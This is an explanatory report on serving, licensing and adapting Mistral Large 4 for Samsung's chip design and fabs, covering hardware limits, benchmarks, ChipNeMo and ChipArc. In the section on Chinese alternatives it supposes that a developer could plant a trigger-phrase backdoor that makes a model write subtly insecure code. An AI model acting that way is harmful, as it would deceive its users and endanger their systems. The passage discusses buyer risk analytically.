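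Long inputs are likely in a fab, where an engineer might attach a machine's log along with reports on similar cases. When the cache is full, the server has to make requests wait, throw away notes that it will later need to recompute, or move some of the cache into ordinary memory. Singh (2026) tested the last option with long inputs in *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5*. Moving the cache raised total output 5.8 times and cut the wait for the first token from 60 seconds to 10.

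Compressing the weights further saves memory but makes the model's output differ more from the original's. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* measured how often compressed versions chose the same most likely next token as the full model. A 4-bit version of 605 GB agreed 97.8% of the time, a 2-bit version of 378 GB 95.6%, and the smallest, at 233 GB, 90.6%. Many of the differences are harmless, such as one synonym in place of another, but a changed digit in a process temperature would not be. According to Digital Matters, Mistral found no loss of accuracy from its own 4-bit release on the tests it listed. Samsung would still need to test the compressed model's accuracy on its own tasks.

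### How fast it can run

When a model generates text, the processors usually spend more time reading its weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per token.

A server with eight B300s can read about 64,000 GB a second, or about 8,000 GB a second for each B300. With 8-bit weights, each token requires reading 49 GB, so the limit is about 1,300 tokens a second. If the model used all its weights for every token, the limit would be about 60. Eight H200s read about 4,800 GB a second each, which would put the limit at about 780, but the model would not fit on that server.

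The estimate of 1,300 assumes that the model serves a single user with a short input and produces one token at a time, and that the eight processors share the weights equally and exchange results instantly. None of these assumptions fully holds in practice. With a 131,072-token input, for instance, the processors also read about 13 GB of cache for each new token, which lowers the limit to about 1,000.

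When many people use the model at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the processors read more of the weights at each step. With enough users, they read nearly all 1,060 GB, which takes about 17 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 60 tokens a second, which is still much faster than people read. Because each pass through the weights produces a token for every user, 90 users would together get up to 5,400 tokens a second.

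Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured Large 4 at 161 tokens a second (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Even a busy cloud service can exceed 60 tokens a second by spreading the model over more processors or by having a small model predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check.

Measurements on a similar model suggest how many people one server can support. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes running GLM-5.1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 754 billion parameters. On eight H200 GPUs, 90% of requests got their first token within 59 seconds before the software was tuned and within 3.8 seconds afterward. A server with eight B200 GPUs met all of the project's speed targets with 90 users.

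If 500 Samsung engineers used a model at once and each server could handle 90 of them, Samsung would need six servers, or 48 processors. Large 4 is bigger than GLM-5.1, so it might need twice as many. That would still be a tiny fraction of the 50,000 processors in the AI factory that Samsung and NVIDIA announced. Running programs that work on their own for hours, or training the model further, would take far more capacity than answering people's questions.

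Newer hardware will loosen these limits. vLLM (2026) reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the earlier GB200 system and produced 7.8 times as much output per processor in an early test. Much of the rest of the gain presumably comes from faster arithmetic and better software.

However, running the model in-house is unlikely to save money. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service. Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-processor server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to be cheaper. At 60 tokens a second per user, that means at least 280 answers in progress at all times. The comparison leaves out the charge for input tokens, so a company that submits long logs would break even sooner. Samsung can also buy servers instead of renting them. But factory and office use varies over the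 day, and idle processors cost nearly as much as busy ones.

### What the licence allows

Mistral released Large 4 under its Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the MIT licence, which is one of the most permissive in common use. According to Cornelißen, the new licence lets anyone use, change, further train and share the model, including commercially. Samsung could therefore adapt Large 4 to its own data and run it in-house without paying Mistral.

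The main restriction is on companies that sell access to models. Anyone who runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers hosted services that let outsiders use the model and give them meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. It does not cover a product that uses the model only for specific built-in functions.

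This matters for Samsung's plan to connect foundry customers to its AI systems. Samsung could probably build Large 4 into a design-checking tool that returns a fixed kind of report without further permission, but it would probably need permission to let customers ask the model anything. Cornelißen points out that the licence doesn't define how much control over the inputs counts as meaningful, and advises companies near the boundary to ask Mistral.

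The licence's mention of affiliates could also restrict Samsung Electronics. Its affiliate Samsung SDS sells cloud and AI services to other companies. If that business counts as Model as a Service and SDS counts as an affiliate under the licence, Samsung Electronics might need Mistral's permission even for work inside its own fabs. Samsung has probably settled the question in its direct agreement with Mistral.

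Large 3 carries fewer conditions because Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, including selling access to the model. But Samsung can't assume that every Mistral model is free to use. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which applied to a different model, gave no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and Samsung's chip division takes in more than that every half hour.

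### How Large 4 compares with other models

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Large 4's results only partly support this, and the best closed models are far ahead. The table compares Large 4 with three Chinese open-weight models and with Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. The Intelligence Index is Artificial Analysis's combined score across many kinds of tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change written by AI. The last column shows results from blind comparisons that Mistral published, in which people chose the better of two answers to a coding request.

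| Model | Intelligence Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | How often people preferred Large 4 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 19.7% | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 19.3% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 17.8% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | not given | 17.3% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 46% | 22% |

Large 4 did better on coding than on the general index, which fits Mistral's focus on coding and cybersecurity for much of the last weeks of training. That training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. The day after Large 4's release, Cornelißen reported that China's Moonshot was about to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on the same test.

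Claude Opus 5.5, the closed model in the table, is far ahead on FrontierCode. Cornelißen gives its score as 46%, more than twice Large 4's. The two models may not have been tested with the same settings, since Mistral compares Large 4 only with open models and doesn't say which of the model's three reasoning modes it used. A longer reasoning mode or a better agent program around the model can raise a score. Franzen describes how the ranking on another coding test, DeepSWE, changed when its leaderboard used each model's best published configuration. Still, different settings are unlikely to explain a gap of about 26 percentage points, and the human comparisons also put Large 4 behind.

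Large 4 matched GLM-5.3, its closest open rival, on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index while using 47% fewer tokens per task. A company with a fixed number of processors can therefore finish more tasks with Large 4.

None of these tests involves chip design or factory data. A model that is weaker at general programming might summarise maintenance reports just as well, and further training on Samsung's data could help it with tasks that no public model has been trained on. The scores are a better guide to difficult, open-ended work such as writing and checking design code, where the best closed models probably have a large advantage.

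### What a buyer gains and gives up

A company that holds the weights can run the model behind its own firewall (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*), retrain it however it likes, and decide when it changes. Mistral's chief scientist, quoted in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), describes the benefit of building security systems without worrying that the supplier will suddenly withdraw the model. Factory systems benefit too, because Samsung would otherwise have to retest them whenever a supplier changed its model.

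A buyer that runs its model in-house gives up capability compared with closed models, and the gap can grow. Closed models improve every few months, and cloud customers get each new version on release. A company with its own adapted model has to install the new weights, repeat the adaptation and test everything again, so it may stay on an old version longer than it would like.

A company that runs the model in-house also has to keep the servers running, control access and fix security problems, which a cloud supplier would otherwise do. Mistral has said that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's computers, and that it will tighten the safeguards over the coming months. A company running its own copy will get those improvements only if it installs them.

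How much the lost capability matters depends partly on how easily Samsung can check the model's answers. If a test program can show within seconds whether a piece of code works, Samsung can have a weaker model make ten attempts and keep a version that passes. But if engineers need a week of trial wafers to check the model's explanation for a drop in yield, each wrong answer is expensive. A better model could be very valuable for that kind of work, but the work also tends to involve the data that Samsung most wants to keep in-house.

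Samsung does not have to use one model for everything, and it already uses closed models for some of its programming work. The sensible comparison is therefore between Large 4 and the other models Samsung could run on its own machines, including the Chinese ones.

### The Chinese alternatives

Based on the published scores, a buyer that cared only about general ability would probably choose a Chinese open-weight model over Large 4. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also cheaper to use as a service, at an average of $0.60 per task on the Intelligence Index against $2.06 for Large 4, according to Cornelißen. Mistral itself offers Chinese models to its customers, listing Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 in its documentation.

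Running a Chinese model in-house does not by itself send any data to China. The weights are a file of numbers that a company can run on machines with no internet connection. This is the main argument for using Chinese models, and it is enough for many companies.

Other companies worry about what the developer might have put into the model. A developer could train it to write subtly insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and a buyer would be unlikely to find this by inspecting the weights. A French or American developer could do the same, so the difference is how much the buyer trusts the developer and whether it could sue. Some buyers also have customers or government clients who would object to a Chinese model, however safe it was. Mistral appeals to these buyers by stressing that it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe.

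Samsung has not said whether it considered a Chinese model, but it has more reason than most companies to avoid one. It competes with Chinese memory makers, and a joint project with a Chinese AI developer would bring that developer's engineers close to know-how that South Korean law protects from transfer abroad. Samsung could avoid that risk by downloading the weights and adapting the model alone, but it would then go without the developer's help, and such help is a large part of what Mistral is offering.

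## How is a general language model adapted to chip engineering?

Companies adapt a language model to chip engineering by training it further on their own documents and tasks, giving it documents to read with each question, and letting it run design software. Only the first method changes the model's weights. Samsung hasn't published its method, so the evidence comes from other developers. Much of it is from NVIDIA, and nearly all of it is about chip design rather than manufacturing.

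Engineers describe a digital circuit in code, often in a language called Verilog. This code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), specifies the registers that hold data and the logic that updates them. Engineers simulate the code to check that it behaves correctly. Synthesis software then turns it into logic gates, and layout software places the gates on the chip and wires them together. Engineers control these programs with scripts, and they may have to revise the code if a problem appears at any stage.

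### Preparing the documents

A chip company's raw files make poor training material because they include many copies of the same report, files generated by software, and old specifications that contradict newer ones. For *ACE-RTL* (2026), Deng, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA filtered about five million files of public hardware code down to 157,000, or 3%. They removed duplicates, machine-generated files, very short and very long files, code with syntax errors, and anything that closely resembled their test questions.

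The team then had general language models turn these files into 1.7 million exercises. In some, the task was to write code that meets a specification, and in others it was to add a missing feature to a design or fix a deliberate bug. Another model graded how well each specification matched its code on a scale of one to five, and the team discarded anything that scored below three.

Samsung's files are probably cleaner than public code, since engineers have used them to make real chips, but many will be out of date. If a folder holds three versions of a timing margin, usually a senior engineer with other work to do has to identify the current one. Sorting the files this way could easily cost more than the computing.

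### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats the original training process on text from one field. The model predicts each next token in the company's documents, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen et al., 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as L = −Σ log p(xₖ | x₁…xₖ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 50% adds 0.7. Over billions of tokens, the model learns the company's vocabulary, its coding habits and many of its facts.

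In *ChipNeMo* (2023), Liu, Ene and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way at NVIDIA. *ChipAlign* (2024) reports that the training text contained 24 billion tokens. Training took 20,500 processor-hours, or just under a week on 128 of NVIDIA's A100 processors. That was 1.2% of the computing used to train the original model.

A rough calculation suggests that the same job would need about 30% less arithmetic with Mistral's Large 4, because it uses 49 billion weights per token instead of 70 billion. But it would need far more memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its next correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For Large 4's 1.05 trillion weights, this comes to about 17,000 GB, which would require eight B300 servers, not counting working space, compared with one server for running the model.

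The main danger is that the model forgets general skills while learning the new material. ChipNeMo scored slightly lower on general academic tests after its training. When the team tried larger adjustments at each step, the model got better at predicting the training text but worse on every kind of test except coding. They also tried starting from a finished chat model, Llama 2 Chat, but the result followed instructions so badly that they called it useless. Samsung would therefore probably want a copy of Mistral's model from before its instruction training, which a partner is more likely to get than an ordinary customer.

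Facts learned this way are also hard to update. An engineer can correct a margin in a document within a minute, but the old value stays in the weights until someone trains the model again. Until then, the model may output it without any sign of uncertainty.

### Fine-tuning on worked tasks

Fine-tuning uses pairs of requests and good answers, such as a request for a script and the script an engineer wrote. The training software again adjusts the weights, but typically measures error only on the tokens of the answer. Fine-tuning takes far less data than continued pretraining. Liu and colleagues used about 1,400 examples from chip design, mixed with 128,000 general conversations, and needed 840 processor-hours for the largest model. The 1,400 examples improved its ability to write correct scripts by 18%.

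The model can easily memorize so few examples. When the team trained it on the chip examples more than once, it began to repeat answers from them in response to unrelated questions.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 hold 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training so few weights limits how much the model can learn. Liu and colleagues tried LoRA for continued pretraining and got much lower accuracy on chip questions than from training all the weights. *ChipLingo* (2026) points to the same weakness on tasks that require many detailed facts. LoRA is better suited to teaching a model the format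 of a bug report than to teaching it a thousand process rules.

### Reinforcement learning against checkable results

Reinforcement learning, which Mistral also used on Large 4, rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. It suits hardware code because a program can check whether the code compiles and whether the simulated circuit gives the right outputs.

*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) uses a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes 32 answers to each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and 8 of the 32 answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 before any scaling. If all 32 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs tasks that the model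 can already solve occasionally.

The training also needs a fast way to check answers. The study generates 256 answers per training step, from eight problems. If each simulation took a minute, a thousand steps would take about 4,300 hours of simulation, which a large cluster could finish in a day. If each check required a five-hour layout run, the same training would take about 1.3 million hours.

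A weak check does lasting damage because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If a test omits an input, nothing discourages the model from writing circuits that fail on it.

### Retrieval

A retrieval system splits the company's documents into short passages, converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. NVIDIA's system held 1,800 documents, split into 67,000 passages of about 512 characters, and gave the model the eight best matches. Liu and colleagues also trained the small search model on 3,000 examples from chip design, after which it performed twice as well.

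The system can use a new document as soon as someone adds it, and its answers can cite their sources. It can also retrieve an outdated document. It does less well when the answer is spread over several documents or the question uses different words from the text, which Liu and colleagues found to be typical of engineers' real questions. The model can misread the right passage and give a wrong answer that looks reliable because it has a citation.

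Retrieving more text can make an adapted model less accurate. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested one such model on questions about software that simulates how transistors are made and behave. The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 64.0% when the system added an overly broad set of retrieved text.

A long input window can't replace the search either. NVIDIA's 67,000 passages contain about 34 million characters, or very roughly 8.5 million tokens, and Large 4 accepts at most a million at once. However, the complete manual for one design tool might well fit.

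### Connecting the model to design software

A model can also write a command, have the design software run it, and use the result to choose its next step. A program that lets a model work this way is called an agent. An agent needs no training data, but it requires computing time and often licences for commercial design tools.

Giving a language model chip-design tools can make it worse at writing hardware code. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested several models on 92 hardware coding tasks, with and without a compiler and a simulator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 47% of the tasks when answering directly and 42% with the tools. For the open-weight Kimi K2.5, the share fell from 34% to 22%. Some of the loss came from agents that crashed or failed to finish, as 39% of Kimi's runs did. When the researchers told the agents to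 read every file, write a plan, make the changes, check them and then stop, Gemini's share rose to 48%.

How a model uses a tool's output matters more than how often it runs the tool. GLM-4.7 compiled its code about six times per task but solved only 28% of the tasks. Gemini ran a simulation in 27% of its correct attempts and 8% of its incorrect ones. This may be partly because it reached simulation on the tasks it was already handling well.

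Commercial suppliers are now building tools for AI agents. NVIDIA said at a chip-design conference in July that agents can call its fast solvers like any other tool (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Samsung's experience with Claude Code showed that a company has to limit what an agent may change.

### What Mistral sells for this

In March 2026, Mistral launched Forge, a product for companies that want to train models on their own data. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* describes continued training on internal documents, code and operating records, followed by further training for particular tasks and reinforcement learning based on the customer's measures of success. It lists ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among the organisations that have trained models with Mistral.

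Mistral AI's *Forge* product page lists most of the methods described above. Forge can generate artificial training examples, including cases that are rare in real records. It offers ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps a record of each model, dataset and training run, tests new versions for lost abilities, and can return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse. These features address the forgetting problem if the customer writes good tests.

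VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* reported that customers can train models on Mistral's computers or entirely in their own data centres. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Cloudera* says that customers of that partnership can run models on machines with no outside connection. Training in its own data centres and running models on disconnected machines would both fit Samsung's promise to keep its data inside its own infrastructure.

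Samsung has not said that it will use Forge. Mistral's launch post and product page don't include scores from before and after training, so buyers can't tell from them how much Forge improves a model. They don't list a price either. VentureBeat pointed out that most organisations lack the expertise to design this kind of training. Samsung has trained its own language models, so it may need less help with training than most of Mistral's customers.

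### ChipNeMo, the early test

ChipNeMo is still one of the most detailed public accounts of adapting a language model inside a chip company. Liu and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on NVIDIA's hardware code, test programs, specifications and documentation, along with some public text. They then fine-tuned the models and tested the largest on three jobs.

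- **Answering engineers' questions.** NVIDIA's designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, test programs and the company's build system. People graded the answers on a seven-point scale, and ChipNeMo scored 6.0.
- **Writing scripts for design tools.** ChipNeMo wrote more than 70% of the simple scripts correctly. On a Python tool that NVIDIA had built for itself, GPT-4 and the unadapted Llama model got almost nothing right, because they had never seen its commands.
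- **Summarising bugs and suggesting who should fix them.** On 30 bugs with long histories, ChipNeMo scored above 5 out of 7, but GPT-4 did better on all the bug tasks. Liu and colleagues put this down to the small part that specialised knowledge plays in summarising.

Training also improved question-answering scores more than retrieval did. Without retrieval, ChipNeMo scored 3.31 points higher than the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Retrieval added 2.05 points to Llama's score but only 0.56 to ChipNeMo's, because ChipNeMo's training had already covered much of what the search returned. When both models used retrieval, ChipNeMo still led by 1.81 points. ChipNeMo without retrieval scored about 1.3 points higher than Llama with it.

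This was a strong result for training, but retrieval was weak at the time. Eight passages of 512 characters fill less than two pages, and Llama 2 used them poorly by today's standards. NVIDIA also wrote the questions and tested its own model. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes the company using ChipNeMo and a related model to explain complex hardware blocks to junior designers.

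### Does adaptation still pay?

General models have become far better at programming since 2023, so a company has less to gain from teaching them a public language such as Verilog. Early this year, however, Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA still found a benefit. They fine-tuned a model on their 1.7 million exercises, and its pass rate was up to 21.45% higher than those of strong general models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. They noted that specialised models tend to be worse at planning, following instructions and reasoning over long texts, so their full system used the specialised model to write the code and Claude 4 to diagnose the errors.

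In November, researchers at the Belgian chip research centre imec got very good results without a specialised model. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Kimi K3, a general open-weight model, tests each draft and keeps only improvements. It solved an average of 88.7 of 92 hardware coding tasks. The researchers also ran NVIDIA's system with Kimi K3 in place of its specialised model, and it solved 83.3. NVIDIA has not released the specialised model, and imec ran one attempt at a time instead of five, so the original system might have done better.

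Training can help more with private or obscure tools. The adapted model for transistor simulation scored 85.6% overall, against 46.6% for GPT-4o and about 50% for two DeepSeek models. The gap depended heavily on the topic. On general physical models, GPT-4o was only three points behind, at 90.9%. On running simulations, the adapted model scored 86.1% and GPT-4o 61.1%, but a DeepSeek model with retrieval reached 80.6%. Training added a lot where a general model didn't know the commands, but much less where one could look them up. These general models are now old, and newer ones would probably narrow the gap further.

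These results support ChipNeMo's finding about private knowledge but weaken the case for training a model on ordinary hardware code. It would make sense for Samsung to begin with retrieval and tool access, then fine-tune on tasks where the model keeps failing. Continued pretraining is worth trying last, for knowledge spread over too many documents to look up. Samsung's engineers probably have a lot of knowledge like that, but nobody outside the company can measure how much.

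### Writing hardware code

CVDP, a set of 783 problems that NVIDIA introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), is a widely used test of this skill. The problems include writing new code, changing or completing existing code, and fixing bugs. A hidden test program simulates each answer and checks whether it passes. The table gives results for tasks that a model can solve from the prompt alone and for harder tasks set inside a small project.

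| Date | Model and method | Prompt-only tasks passed | Project tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 34% | about 30% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 59% | 47% |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3, first draft | 60% | not given |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 with testing and repair | 95% | 96% |

The last two rows come from the ChipArc study. On the 302 prompt-only tasks, Kimi K3's first draft was hardly better than Gemini's single attempt in March. Testing and repair raised the number of tasks Kimi K3 passed from 182 to 286. The system had the model write up to five drafts, picked the best, and sent the test's error messages back with a request for a fix. It accepted a new version only if it got further through the test than the old one. If the repairs stalled, the system started over.

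This cost $1.04 in model fees per solved task, which is trivial compared with an engineer's wages. But ChipArc could use the official scoring test to guide its repairs. Engineers often don't have such a test, and for a new circuit somebody has to write one first.

ChipArc also solved about 38 of 43 tasks in ChipBench, a newer set with more realistic designs. The study did not include a Mistral model, but Mistral's Large 4 scored slightly above Kimi K3 on the general coding test FrontierCode, so it would probably do about as well in a similar system.

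### Scripts, verification and bugs

Scripts may be the easiest of these jobs to hand over, because an engineer can run one and see immediately whether it works. But general models are trained on few scripts for commercial layout tools, because companies rarely publish them. *iScript* (2026) describes the usual remedy, applied to Cadence's Innovus layout software. Its developers continued pretraining a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on raw scripts to teach it the commands, then fine-tuned it on requests with step-by-step solutions. Samsung could do this cheaply, since an eight-billion-parameter model is less than 1% of the size of Large 4.

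Verification, which means checking whether a design is correct, takes much longer. Engineers can spend years on it, as SiliconANGLE noted. A language model can write test programs and assertions (rules that the circuit must never break). *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes newer systems that also choose which situation to test next, read the simulator's output and revise their own tests. The survey recommends counting failed repairs and simulation runs as well as the final result, because a system that needs hundreds of attempts may not be practical.

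Public scores are less informative about verification than about writing code. In CVDP, 187 problems involve writing test programs or assertions, and scoring them requires a commercial simulator from Cadence, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). Researchers who rely on free software often leave these problems out. Published verification systems are also hard to compare because each uses different tools and tests, as *AgentDV* (2026) notes.

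Bug triage means working out what a reported fault is, how serious it is and who should fix it. ChipNeMo's results suggest that a good general model can summarise a fault report without special training, but finding the cause often requires knowledge of earlier faults. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting the ChipArc agents read short notes about repairs to other designs. The agents fixed an average of 31.0 of 33 difficult designs with the notes, compared with 27.7 without them. They cited notes on failed repairs more often than notes on successful ones. If Samsung's engineers wrote down what did not work, those records could be among the company's most useful documents.

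The ChipArc agents were tested on 56 bugs in large public projects, which typically had about 17,000 lines of code. They produced 54 repairs that passed the official tests, but these repairs looked worse on closer inspection.

### Why passing code may be unfit to manufacture

The imec team compared 46 of those repairs with the original correct code and found that 13 were faulty. One left the bug in place, so a network receiver still marked every valid packet as an error. Another made a processor stop with an error on certain memory instructions. Of the 448 designs that passed CVDP's tests, at least 31 were wrong, and fewer than half had a reference to compare them with.

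A test program tries only some of the possible inputs, so it can miss faults. The imec team measured how much the tests miss by changing working designs slightly so that they behaved differently. CVDP's tests rejected 74% of the altered designs, and ChipBench's rejected 93%. *GateTruth* (2026) audited 46 benchmark designs in a similar way, and the typical test caught 74% of the inserted faults. In the imec study, a stopwatch circuit that had passed its test failed 21 of 40 repeat tests with different random inputs, so it had first passed by luck.

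Formal checking finds some of these errors by searching every permitted sequence of inputs up to a set length. The imec team used it on a small encryption circuit that had already passed simulation, and found that the circuit ignored a new start signal arriving just after the previous job finished. Simulation had missed the fault because its tests always left a gap between jobs. The repair took eight lines, but correcting the circuit in a finished chip would have required making a new version.

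A circuit has to be fast, small and efficient as well as correct. The first version of the encryption circuit passed every CVDP test but could run at only about 49 MHz. After 1,492 evaluations and $55 in model fees, the system produced a version that ran at 680 MHz with a third of the logic area. The first version was a naive draft, so the improvement doesn't show that the system can match a good engineer.

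Speed is especially hard to judge from the code because it depends on the length of the wires, which nobody knows until the layout is done. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could fix 30 circuits that were too slow for their clocks, and measured the results after a full layout. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, fixed 53.3% of them, but its average design scored 7% worse on a combined measure of area and delay. Many designs that met their timing targets before layout missed them afterwards. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the share of circuits fixed is probably higher now.

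### One failed timing check, three answers

In this invented example, a circuit runs at 1 GHz, so each clock cycle lasts 1.00 nanosecond (ns). A signal leaves one register, passes through some logic and must reach the next register at least 0.05 ns before the next clock tick, so its deadline is 0.95 ns. The timing report shows that it arrives at 1.07 ns. The slack, which is the deadline minus the arrival time, is −0.12 ns, and the check fails because the slack is negative. The engineer pastes the report into the language model and asks why this path began to fail after yesterday's change and how to fix it.

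A general model correctly explains the numbers and attributes the timing failure to too much logic in the path for one cycle. It suggests adding a register in the middle to give the signal two cycles to get through. This is standard advice, but the output would then arrive one cycle later, and the memory controller that reads it is designed for the old timing. The general model has no information about this requirement. If the engineer forgets it too, the fix will resolve the timing failure but produce a wrong result.

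**A general model with retrieval** finds the record of yesterday's change, which widened a counter from 24 bits to 32, and the specification that sets when the output must arrive. It recommends a faster adder for the counter and keeps the number of cycles the same. It also takes a cell's delay from a guide to the previous manufacturing process, an error the engineer notices because the answer cites the guide.

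**An adapted model without retrieval** recognises the company's names for the cells on the path. It writes a working script that makes the in-house timing tool list every other path through the same counter. The other two models would have needed the manual to do this. But its training ended months ago, so it has no information about yesterday's change. Instead, it gives a change to the clock as the cause, the most common one in the old reports it was trained on, and states this as confidently as the rest of its answer.

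An adapted model with retrieval and access to the tools could combine the correct parts of these answers. It would read the change record, replace the adder, check that the circuit still behaves the same, and run an early timing estimate. If that estimate shows a slack of +0.03 ns but the real wires add another 0.05 ns of delay, the path fails again by 0.02 ns. The engineer would find this out only after a full layout run, which takes so much time and computing that TicTacBench did not let its agents use one while they worked.

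## What can AI do in a chip factory, and where do language models fit?

Chipmakers use AI to find chip flaws in images, detect machine faults, predict measurements, adjust process settings and plan maintenance. Most of these systems are small, specialised models that work on images or numbers, and a language model would be a poor replacement. Language models are better suited to reading what engineers write about the machines, writing analysis code and coordinating the specialised models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested some of these uses, mostly outside production and often on public or artificial data.

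### One wafer's trip through the fab

A fab builds chips in layers, and each layer takes a similar series of steps. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, a fluid washes part of the coating away, and an etching machine removes the film under the gaps. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat or change the silicon's electrical properties.

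The machines send data to the fab's computers throughout the process. All the major equipment makers support a common standard, SECS/GEM, which carries alarms, process readings and recipe settings, according to *SemiFA* (2026). If a machine has 100 sensors and records each one once a second, a two-minute step would produce 12,000 readings, and 500 such steps would produce 6 million for a single wafer. Even at one token per reading, that is six times what Mistral's Large 4 can take in at once.

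A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would complete about 19 such steps every second. A specialised model with a few million weights can easily keep up with that on one processor.

Between steps, machines measure properties such as film thickness and line width on some of the wafers, and inspection machines photograph the surface. After the last layer, probes test every chip electrically. The results form a wafer map, which marks the position of each failed chip. Engineers and technicians also write shift notes, maintenance records and incident reports.

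The electrical test is the most reliable of these checks, but it comes late. If a machine that handles 100 wafers a day develops a fault that only this test reveals, six weeks later, 4,200 more wafers may have the same flaw by then. Most established uses of AI are meant to find the problem sooner.

### Why a small gain in yield is worth so much

A common first estimate of yield is Y = exp(−A × D), where A is the area of a chip and D is the density of fatal defects. A × D is the average number of such defects per chip. If defects fall at random, exp(−A × D) is the chance that a chip has none.

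For a chip of 1 square centimetre, cutting the defect density D from 0.5 to 0.4 defects per square centimetre raises the yield from 60.7% to 67.0%. A wafer with 600 of these chips would then give 402 good ones instead of 364, about 10.5% more. The gain is greater for larger chips. The same cut in defects gives 2.5% more good chips if each one covers 0.25 square centimetres, and 49% more if each covers 4 square centimetres.

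Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips escape them than the formula predicts. Memory chips also have spare rows and columns that can replace faulty ones. Stacking lowers the yield of HBM, because one bad chip can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 chips has a 99% chance of surviving the stacking process, 88.6% of the stacks work. Raising that chance to 99.5% increases the share to 94.2%.

Even a 1% gain would be worth a lot to Samsung. If it had got 1% more good memory chips from the same wafers in the first nine months of 2026 and sold them at the same prices, its revenue would have been about 3.4 trillion won higher. For comparison, Mistral's entire funding round was 4.7 trillion won.

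### The specialised models

| Use | Data | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Defect classification | Inspection images, wafer maps | Convolutional networks, vision transformers |
| Fault detection | Sensor readings during a step | Fixed limits, anomaly detectors |
| Virtual metrology (predicting measurements) | Sensor readings, plus measurements of some wafers | Decision-tree ensembles, neural networks |
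| Run-to-run control (adjusting settings) | Measurements of earlier wafers | Control formulas, sometimes with learned predictions |
| Maintenance planning | Sensor trends, repair records | Statistical failure models, decision trees |

A convolutional network detects small visual patterns anywhere in an image and can sort flaws into known types, such as particles and scratches. A vision transformer compares patches of the image, using the same attention step as a language model. *Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Classification with Tiny Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a very small one to classify wafer maps with up to four overlapping defect patterns. The pattern of failed chips can hint at a cause. A ring around the edge might come from uneven etching, and a thin line might come from a scratch during handling.

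Classifiers can only choose among the defect types they have learned, which is a weakness when a new process produces unfamiliar defects. *Evaluating Modern Visual Anomaly Detection Approaches in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes another method, visual anomaly detection, which trains only on images of defect-free samples and highlights the pixels that look different. It can flag a flaw that nobody has seen before, but an engineer still has to identify it.

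Fault detection uses sensor readings taken while a machine is running. The simplest version sets an upper and a lower limit for each sensor. These limits miss faults in which every reading is within its limits but the combination is odd, for instance when the pressure is normal only because a valve is open much wider than usual. An anomaly detector learns which combinations are normal and scores how unusual each new set of readings is. Engineers decide how high the score must be to set off an alarm.

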